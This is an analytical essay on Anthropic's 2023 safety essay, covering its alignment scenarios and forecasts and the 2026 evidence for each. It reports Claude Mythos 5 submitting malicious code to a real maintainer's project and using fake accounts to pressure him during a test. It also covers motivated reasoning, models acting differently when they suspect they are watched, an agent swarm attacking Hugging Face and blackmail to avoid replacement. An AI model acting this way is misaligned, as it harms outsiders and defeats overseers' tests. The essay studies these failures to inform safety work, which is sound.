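# Anthropic's 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" and the disclosure of AI risk without probabilities

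## What the 2023 essay says

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, explains why the company expected AI to become very powerful soon, what could go wrong, and what it planned to do about it. The essay's central passage concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and keep to the limits that its developers intend. Anthropic wrote that alignment might turn out to be easy, hard or impossible, and described a different course of action for each case. It did not say how likely it thought any of them was.

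Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Several of the founders had worked on the "scaling laws" described below and had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. When Anthropic published its essay on the dangers of this technology, it had just begun to bring Claude to market, because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

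### The argument

The argument starts from computing power. AI systems improve through more training data, more computation and better algorithms, and in the mid-2010s some of Anthropic's future founders began to suspect that total computation mattered most. They plotted the computation going into the largest models and found that it was growing tenfold a year, far faster than Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips. In 2019 they made their hunch precise by working out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its developers enlarge it and train it on more data.

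At that time the same researchers thought AI progress might be blocked by difficulties with handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, learning quickly, transferring skills between tasks, and long-term memory. By 2023 they no longer considered the first two barriers. Money was not yet a limit either, since training a model still cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. AI tools had also begun to make AI researchers more productive, creating a feedback loop that could make the final stage of progress especially fast. Anthropic concluded that it might be possible to automate most or all knowledge work in the not-too-distant future.

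"Core Views on AI Safety" describes two kinds of risk, technical and social. On the technical side, Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. The essay adds that checking such systems becomes harder as they improve, just as a novice chess player cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. On the social side, it says that rapid progress would upset employment and the balance of power between nations, and could set off races in which companies or governments deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

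In "Core Views on AI Safety," Anthropic argued for studying AI safety empirically because it thought the range of possible systems, failures and remedies was too large to explore by theory alone. Theorists had long worried, for example, that neural networks would get stuck in poor solutions during training, which mostly didn't happen, but hardly anyone foresaw that tiny changes to an input could fool a working network. Anthropic likewise described its own plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more. It also held that much of the necessary research needs frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time. Its case for building such models depends mostly on this claim.

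Anthropic observed that some safety researchers hold strong opinions about how dangerous AI will be. It had found even the near-term behaviour of AI systems very difficult to predict, so it took no strong stance and divided the range of possibilities into three scenarios.

### The scenarios

| Scenario | What is true in it | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Safety failures in advanced AI carry very little chance of catastrophe. Existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. The main risks are toxicity, deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power. | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, and perhaps turn towards helping policymakers with structural risks. |
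| Intermediate | Catastrophe is a possible or even plausible outcome. Preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, but enough focused work can succeed. | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread those methods. |
| Near-pessimistic | Anthropic gives no separate definition; the case borders on the pessimistic one. | Possibly channel collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. |
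| Pessimistic | AI safety is essentially unsolvable: people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more capable than they are. They must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. | Provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can act. |

The "existing techniques" in the optimistic scenario are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method, a model judges and revises answers against a written list of principles, which replaces much of the human feedback. The optimistic scenario holds if these methods also work on far stronger systems. Even then, somebody could use an obedient AI to do great harm. The definition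 rules out catastrophe from failures of safety techniques, but misuse remains among the main risks.

The intermediate scenario covers the widest range of difficulty. Anthropic expected to make a lot of progress at the easier end by refining techniques like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, the best hope would be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms a person can read.

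The planned responses differ in how firmly they bind anyone. Anthropic wrote that it "may" change direction in the optimistic scenario, and that its role "could" involve a halt in the near-pessimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job is to supply evidence, and "the world's institutions" are responsible for stopping development. The definition of that scenario implies that Anthropic must stop too, since no one should build very advanced AI under it. But the essay doesn't specify what evidence would lead Anthropic to raise the alarm, or who at the company would decide when to do so.

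The essay includes a rule about the burden of proof. Signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it may be in one unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. This is the strictest commitment in the passage, but how much it requires depends on what evidence counts as sufficient.

### The portfolio approach

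Anthropic called its research plan a "portfolio approach", meaning it would spread its safety work over projects that each help in a different scenario. The portfolio is meant to produce better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of finding out how safe a given system is.

The techniques and the measurements are useful in every scenario, but in different ways. In an optimistic world, the techniques help developers train useful systems, and the measurements show that those systems are safe. In an intermediate world, the techniques may avert a catastrophe, and the measurements confirm that the remaining risk is low. In a pessimistic world, the techniques fail, which is a key sign that the problem has no solution, and the measurements make it possible to convince everyone else of this.

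Anthropic sorted its research into three kinds. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and looks for holes in them. The company compared these two to the defending and attacking teams in a security exercise. "Capabilities" research makes models better at any task, and Anthropic generally did not publish it, to avoid speeding up the field. The essay lists six current directions: mechanistic interpretability; scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI; process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for sound steps instead of successful results; the study of how models generalize from their training data; tests for dangerous failures such as deception; and research on effects on society.

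Anthropic's division of effort among the scenarios is clearer in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where the company also posted a summary of the essay. An Anthropic employee explained there that interpretability was a deliberate bet on pessimistic scenarios, while scalable oversight and process-oriented learning were meant to extend methods that work in easy scenarios to harder ones. He added that the research was, for the moment, in some ways more focused on optimistic scenarios, because progress is easiest there and researchers need the easy techniques before they can study how those techniques fail.

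A critic in the same discussion found a flaw in the portfolio idea: what makes sense in an optimistic world often trades off against what makes sense in a pessimistic one. Scaling models up quickly is fine if alignment is nearly automatic, but very risky if it is nearly impossible. The objection is good, though it doesn't apply to the whole plan. Interpretability research does little damage in any of the scenarios. But building ever larger models to do research on is a single choice the company makes for all scenarios at once, so spreading its work across projects doesn't hedge it.

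### What has a number and what has none

The essay's treatment of alignment can be called qualitative risk disclosure, meaning a public account of what could go wrong, and why, that does not say how likely it is. But Anthropic did commit itself to estimates of likelihood about the pace of AI progress in three places.

Anthropic committed least firmly to its overall picture of rapid progress, including the automation of knowledge work. It thought this picture "more likely than not" to be right, and added that working on AI might have biased its view.

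In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that the leap in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had come mostly from a 250-fold increase in computation, and guessed that another factor of 50 separated GPT-3 from the best models of early 2023. It expected roughly a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years, or about fourfold a year, well below the past rate of tenfold a year. Under the scaling laws, gains depend on the ratio by which computation grows, so a 1,000-fold increase should produce a bigger leap than the 250-fold increase did. Many at the company felt that such a leap could bring human-level performance on most tasks. From this Anthropic derived a likelihood of "greater than 10%" that broadly human-level AI would arrive within a decade, by March 2033.

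Anthropic acknowledged that this forecast was rough. The step from computation to ability rests on intuition, and the company said that most of its internal disagreement was about that step. "Greater than 10%" is also only a lower bound, compatible with both 11% and 90%. Even so, readers can check these statements against events and see which facts they depend on. The essay gives no probabilities for the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, not even lower bounds, and does not rank them by likelihood. Readers on LessWrong noticed the omission, and whether it matters is disputed.

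### How the forecasts have fared

Training computation has grown more slowly than the essay forecast. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so Anthropic's factor of 50 puts the best models of early 2023 near 1.5×10²⁵. The usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days after the essay appeared, is 2×10²⁵. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) relays an estimate of almost 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. That estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI by way of a New York Times chart. Computation therefore grew 50- to 65-fold in three and a half years, whereas steady growth towards the forecast 1,000-fold increase would have reached about 125-fold. To meet the forecast, the largest training run must grow another 15- to 20-fold by March 2028.

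The forecast was reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six, and fourfold annual growth would be enough to meet the forecast. But growth has not been steady. Epoch AI found that the final training run of GPT-5 used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. These figures are all outside estimates, since the companies mostly keep the true ones secret.

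Anthropic disclosed some of the information it had kept secret on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training, and a commenter added that "most" means the very largest Claude models could still exceed 10²⁶. That figure is an increase of five to seven times over the 2023 baseline. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, the one factor that the footnote had expressly left out of its calculation.

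AI ability has risen quickly, using less computation than Anthropic had expected. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on Epoch AI's combined index of ability, above what the earlier trend predicted. It is harder to say whether this amounts to "broadly human-level" AI, because the essay never defines the phrase. OpenAI has claimed qualities close to artificial general intelligence for GPT-6 Astra, but Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, saw many of the usual weaknesses in its test results. The essay's estimate of "greater than 10%" looks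 cautious, since more than six years of the forecast period remain.

The feedback loop has also arrived. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves. AP (2026) reported that an outside analysis in November 2026 found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of the evidence for that is not public. METR, an independent evaluator with deep access to the company, notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that both organizations remain quite uncertain how to interpret it.

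### The essay's second life

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, drew heavily on the essay for a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) repeats whole passages on scaling, frontier models and research directions. It also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had issued that September to tie the development of stronger models to safety measures. The policy fulfilled the essay's promise of public commitments of that kind.

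The statement to senators gives a milder account of the risk than the essay on Anthropic's website. It omits the three scenarios, including the possibility that alignment has no solution, and says only that safe AI may prove easy but that one should prepare for "less optimistic scenarios". It also omits the 1,000-fold and 10% forecasts. The essay's opening sentence compares AI to the industrial and scientific revolutions and then admits that Anthropic is not confident it will go well. The statement keeps the comparison but replaces the admission with a promise of "truly profound" benefits.

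Three years later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published data that AI companies rarely share. He released the curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on the pace of development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He wanted such limits because of "our uncertainties about alignment".

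## Telling which scenario is true

In "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic called finding out which scenario is true one of its top priorities, but warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. That resemblance makes it hard to meet the essay's burden of proof, which requires Anthropic to keep allowing for a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence to stop.

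Under this rule, Anthropic promised only to treat the pessimistic scenario as a real possibility. Treating it as true would have barred the company from building very advanced AI at all. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, was stricter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. He wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenario. Like the essay, he did not say what evidence would be enough.

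A hopeless situation could look fine for two reasons. A model may have bad aims and hide them because it expects people to be watching, or present models may be too weak to have developed the problem yet. A good enough test could expose hidden aims, but no test of a present-day model can directly find a fault that only stronger models will have.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an observer starts by giving each of the three scenarios a probability of one third, which is close to how Olah informally described the average view at Anthropic. A model then passes a set of behavioural tests and, later, an inspection of its internal computations. After each result, the observer multiplies the probability of each scenario by the chance of seeing that result if the scenario were true, then rescales the three products so they add up to 100%.

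| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of passing the behavioural tests | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after passing | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Chance of a clean inspection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability after both | 66% | 12% | 22% |

Passing the behavioural tests is strong evidence against the intermediate scenario, in which a flawed model would usually fail them. But it doesn't help distinguish the other two scenarios, because the model passes in the optimistic one by being safe and in the pessimistic one by hiding its aims. Both columns give a 0.9 chance of passing, so the two scenarios stay equally probable however many such tests the model passes.

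The inspection helps distinguish the scenarios because hiding a thought from someone who can read the computation is harder than behaving well. Here a clean inspection is three times as likely in the optimistic scenario as in the pessimistic one. The pessimistic scenario still has a 22% probability after a clean inspection, which few people would call sufficient evidence of safety. Four clean inspections would reduce that to about 1%, but only if their errors were independent, and the same tool used four times on the same model will probably miss the same things.

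These figures depend heavily on the assumed 0.3 probability that a model with hidden aims passes inspection. If that probability were 0.8, the final figures would be 48%, 9% and 43%, and the observer would have learned almost nothing from the inspection. The same problem arises if the model is weak and has nothing to hide yet. Such a model would pass even in the pessimistic scenario, so the result would reveal little about its successors.

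Anthropic's own argument for mechanistic interpretability is similar but gives no numbers. If its work on supervision and on rewarding sound steps succeeded, Anthropic expected to produce models that seemed aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. That result would mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. The company thought that telling these apart was hardly possible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called the research a "big, risky bet" and hoped that it would one day allow something like a code review of a neural network, which would either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there were none.

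### The Mythos 5 case

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard behavioural evidence is to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

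The institute then investigated why and published its findings that October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. After sixteen, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a long task.

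The written reasoning was unreliable too. Mythos 5 often argued badly that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that a target was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it because it helps the model finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

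They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
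| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The later Claude models, from Opus 5 onwards, did far better than Mythos 5, as one would expect if Anthropic had trained them to respect limits. But they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, something Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. The attack rate would have fallen in the same way if training had not changed their willingness to attack and had only made them better at spotting tests and behaving well in them. Both explanations also fit with more talk of being tested, since more capable models notice more. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude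 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

The reasons in the table's last column somewhat favour the later Claude models, which held back mainly because an attack would be wrong or off-limits. But a model that knows it is in a test could give the same reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack but mostly cited practical obstacles, so a clean score can mean little. Awareness of a test may make a model behave worse if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks someone is grading its morals. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and still attacked in about a third of them.

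Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly 2026) describes simulated work sessions that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI tested three earlier Claude models for sabotage of research and found none. It added that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method could miss such behavior. In the worked example, realistic tests lower the 0.9 in the pessimistic column, but a model that waited until it was confident of success would raise it again.

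### What interpretability had delivered by 2026

The most convincing way to choose between the two explanations would be to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic has come close to doing this once. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) how his colleagues, while training Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, found and removed a dataset that was making the model suspicious of tests. The finished model was less suspicious and also better behaved. If suspicion had been hiding bad behaviour, reducing it should have revealed more. Using this and other methods that examine the model's internals, Leike estimated that awareness of tests had played only a minor part in the year's improvement. Other changes during training may have contributed, though, and the estimate doesn't cover the models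 of late 2026.

The published evidence on those is thinner. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's safety tests. It found that in 43% of them the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect to decide how far to trust the other tests.

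Anthropic's bet on interpretability has partly succeeded. The company now uses it in safety checks, where it can detect internal states that the model's output doesn't mention. This is progress since 2023, when the company's successes were with small language models, but it still falls well short of a code review with strong guarantees.

People disagree about whether reading a model's thoughts will reveal if it is aligned. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) that judging models by their behaviour is likely to become harder as they improve, but that reading their thoughts need not. A more capable model can act aligned more skilfully in a test, but it isn't clear that it can avoid thinking about the act. A reader replied in the LessWrong comments on the post that models already show some ability to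 manipulate their own thoughts, and that training a model on what the inspection finds also gives it a reason to hide them.

Hubinger also wants researchers to build "model organisms", models that they deliberately make misaligned in a known way, including some whose fault only interpretability can detect. Researchers could use these to find the missing number in the worked example, by counting how often their tools overlook a planted fault. They would still be uncertain how well planted faults resemble natural ones.

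### A scale of difficulty

In a Twitter thread in June 2023, Olah replaced the three scenarios with a continuous scale of how difficult AI safety might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible and is marked, in order of difficulty, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. A person's view is a curve showing how they distribute probability along the scale. Some critics of AI companies put nearly all their probability at the hard end, while Anthropic's curve was spread widely.

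Olah described safety research as covering more and more of the probability along this line, starting from the easy end. If existing methods work up to a certain level of difficulty, the chance of a good outcome is the probability that the true difficulty is below that level. Each new method raises the level, and its value is the probability that the true difficulty lies between the old level and the new one. In his LessWrong replies, Olah gave the example of work that raises the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. On this view, RLHF was valuable even if it fails in hard scenarios, because it covers a good part of the easy ones.

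The picture is less helpful at the hard end, where new methods add nothing and researchers can only find out which scenario they are in. Olah accepted this, writing on LessWrong that in most pessimistic scenarios the first goal is to recognise that one is in such a scenario. He hoped to catch deception early, in models that try to deceive before they are good at it, such as small models or large ones partway through training. Another idea was to deliberately supervise weak models badly to see how misalignment develops, so that researchers learn the warning signs while the stakes are low.

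In November 2025, Hubinger used Olah's scale to assess the evidence so far. He thought current models were "pretty well aligned". If alignment only required training away faults that people can easily detect, it would be no harder than building the steam engine, and he expected success. But he still considered an Apollo-sized problem very possible, because nobody had yet met the difficulties that would make alignment that hard. People can still check what models do by reading their output, and the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they often wrote down their bad reasons.

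Hubinger also estimated the likelihood of three ways in which training could produce a model with bad goals. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce such a model, with catastrophic results. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1 to 5%, because models had grown much larger without it happening. He had given a 10 to 15% chance to a second danger, that further training would bring out a malign character. This had happened, but only in mild and visible forms. He had given the highest figure, 20 to 25%, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which reward gathering money and influence. Developers had barely begun such training, so there was almost no evidence either way.

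Two months later, Leike wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. In automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, Anthropic's models had improved markedly within six months. One kind of misconduct, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, had fallen to "essentially 0" and stayed there. But he agreed with Hubinger that all this was alignment "on easy mode", and that no one knew how to align systems whose actions people cannot follow. He hoped for a more modest achievement, a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over.

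The Mythos 5 incident happened six months after Leike's post. It shows that a zero on one test need not carry over to another situation, though it doesn't contradict his figure, which concerned a different kind of misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Jack Clark, another co-founder, had already called current systems only "somewhat aligned" in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thought this was roughly acceptable for now because companies had learned to watch for failures and work on them, but he wanted better techniques before AI systems begin to build their own successors.

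### Whether the middle of the scale is safe

The presumption rule leaves out the intermediate scenarios, but a critic can object that most of them belong under it too. Focused work can prevent a catastrophe in these scenarios only if there is enough time to do it. If very powerful systems arrive before that work is done, progress has to halt while the research catches up, which is what defines the near-pessimistic case. Safety work can take a long time. Steam boilers, for example, went on exploding for more than a century while engineers learned to make them safe.

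The best reply is that AI developers, too, can fail many times and learn from each failure. A commenter argued this in the discussion of Hubinger's post, saying that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage because training costs so much and progress has been so smooth. The counterargument was that progress is smooth but exponential, so each model surpasses its predecessor by a wider margin than the last one did, and the predecessor may have to supervise it. Another participant doubted this because the best models seemed to improve steadily over time, and by less with each release, when measured by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

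In the Mythos 5 incident, the testers noticed, nobody came to harm, and later models attacked less, much as the optimistic commenter would have predicted. But people can learn only from failures they can see and survive. They probably can do both at the easier end of the intermediate range, so the reply succeeds there. At the harder end, where Anthropic thought interpretability was the best hope, the objection holds because a model may fail in ways that its behaviour doesn't reveal, at least until inspection tools are much more reliable than they were in 2026.

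## The case for building frontier models

Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in much stronger models, so safety researchers have to work on the strongest models available. It called this a major reason the company exists. People often confuse this argument with a simpler one, that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful companies should lead. Anthropic made the simpler argument mostly in later texts.

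### Why safety research might need large models

Anthropic granted that researchers could, in principle, do useful safety work on small models, but gave four reasons for thinking that in practice they need large ones.

The most important reason is that the worst problems may arise only in systems near human level. A model can't plan to deceive its overseers, for instance, until it understands that it has overseers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to much effect. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. The motivated reasoning of Mythos 5 supports him, since it appeared during long hacking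 tasks that no model of 2023 could have carried out. But his comparison also weakens the case Anthropic made in 2023. If it is right, the models of that time could teach researchers little about the worst dangers, and were worth building mainly as steps towards later ones.

Frontier models were useful for developing safety methods, some of which work only on large models. Constitutional AI needs a model that can criticise its own answers. In another method, called debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question to help a person judge it. Researchers cannot test whether these methods work on models too weak to criticise or argue.

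Anthropic also wanted to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow, partly because large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's essay saw this unpredictability as a reason to stop scaling. A slight increase in size had taken language models from about 0% to 80% accuracy at adding three-digit numbers. If nobody could foresee that, the critic argued, nobody could foresee when dangerous abilities would emerge. The critic said a prudent company would instead work out how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, to prove that it understood the systems it already had.

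Elsewhere in the discussion, Anthropic's staff agreed that safety properties might change abruptly, but they expected some continuity because even changes that looked sudden tended to take place over roughly a tenfold increase in computation. This is reassuring only if developers train models of intermediate size and study each one before going further. A need for large models in research also wouldn't answer the critic's objection, which is about how soon researchers need still larger ones. The essay doesn't address that. A commenter who returned to the exchange in 2026 called it a "sad missed opportunity". By then, improvements from one model to the next had become too vague to trace as clearly as a new ability to do arithmetic.

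Anthropic's last reason is that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could provide it. On this view, building them makes sense even in a pessimistic scenario. The LessWrong critic replied that a world in which Anthropic sounds the alarm is very close to one in which it is already too late, and that the company hadn't explained how it would make sure of ending up in the first.

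An incident in 2026 supports both sides. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. No one was hurt, and the attack helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress, so frontier models did provide evidence that changed a developer's mind. But he also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would leave at most a year between the warning and a possible disaster.

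### From research to a company

These reasons show at most that safety researchers need access to frontier models. Anthropic added in a footnote that outside access is not enough, because researchers who can only send a model questions through its maker's interface cannot examine its internal computations or retrain it. Anthropic therefore had to develop its own models.

The UK AI Security Institute's study of Mythos 5 illustrates the problem, since its researchers could not test their main explanation without the training data. But researchers can get deep access without owning an AI company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Such arrangements weaken the footnote's argument, although perhaps only a frontier developer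 could have offered one voluntarily.

The essay also leaves out a step that a LessWrong commenter supplied. Large models are expensive to train, and raising the money seems to require releasing products and making deals with companies such as Google and Microsoft. A research organisation that funds its models this way becomes a competitor in the market.

Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. But it thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, which would slow vital research. It called the choice a "balancing act" and gave no rule for making it.

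In his 2023 notes *Anthropic*, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needs a long justification. He also asked why other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. His notes quote "Oliver at Lightcone", who thought that the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders and that, without that trust, it only added another competitor to an arms race.

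Matuschak was largely right about the essay, which mentions corporate governance and hiring only in passing. Amodei gave a fuller answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract talent and customers. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

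This is a better answer to the question about other developers than to the question about incentives. The pressure on Anthropic has grown since 2023. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published his answer less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut.

### The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway

The 2023 essay contains only the beginnings of this second argument. Anthropic warned about races and wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated, "not the ones we hope for". It did not argue that a careful company should lead so that a careless one does not.

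Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument appears in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes a version of the passage that calls the company's position "a calculated bet". The passage refers readers to "our core views", although the essay of that name mainly defends the research argument.

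The two arguments justify different actions. For research, Anthropic needs a model close to the frontier, but it could keep that model private. To lead the industry, it needs to be at or near the front and compete for customers and staff.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on LessWrong under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated the bet by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those figures, stopping alone would be a bad idea. But they don't include the effect of competition. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of developing it first, taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers both figures by seven points, the overall chance falls back to about 60%.

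The bet also requires careful developers to do better than careless ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* argued that if alignment is very hard, Anthropic's systems are as likely to kill everyone as anybody else's, and that safety-conscious leaders would nearly always have to make the same decisions as other leaders to stay in front. The commenter wanted Anthropic to call for a worldwide pause enforced by governments, so that it could stop without being overtaken. How likely alignment is to be that hard therefore matters a great deal. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a LessWrong critique, argues that a 15% chance that alignment needs a pause of ten years or more is enough to make racing look "pretty crazy". It reports that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that this figure was crucial but put the chance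 nearer 5%.

Another objection is that every developer's estimate of how hard alignment will be contains some error, and those who err towards optimism are the most willing to build. Suppose ten developers independently estimate the chance of success, the true figure is 50%, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 65% on average. If building is reasonable only when the chance of success is above 60%, none of the ten should build, but at least one will go ahead about four times in five.

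Anthropic could reply that this selection happens whether or not it takes part, so withdrawing would only leave other optimists to build frontier models. That is reasonable if the others would continue at the same speed. A better remedy is to give the decision to someone who wasn't selected for optimism. Amodei now wants governments to have the power to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

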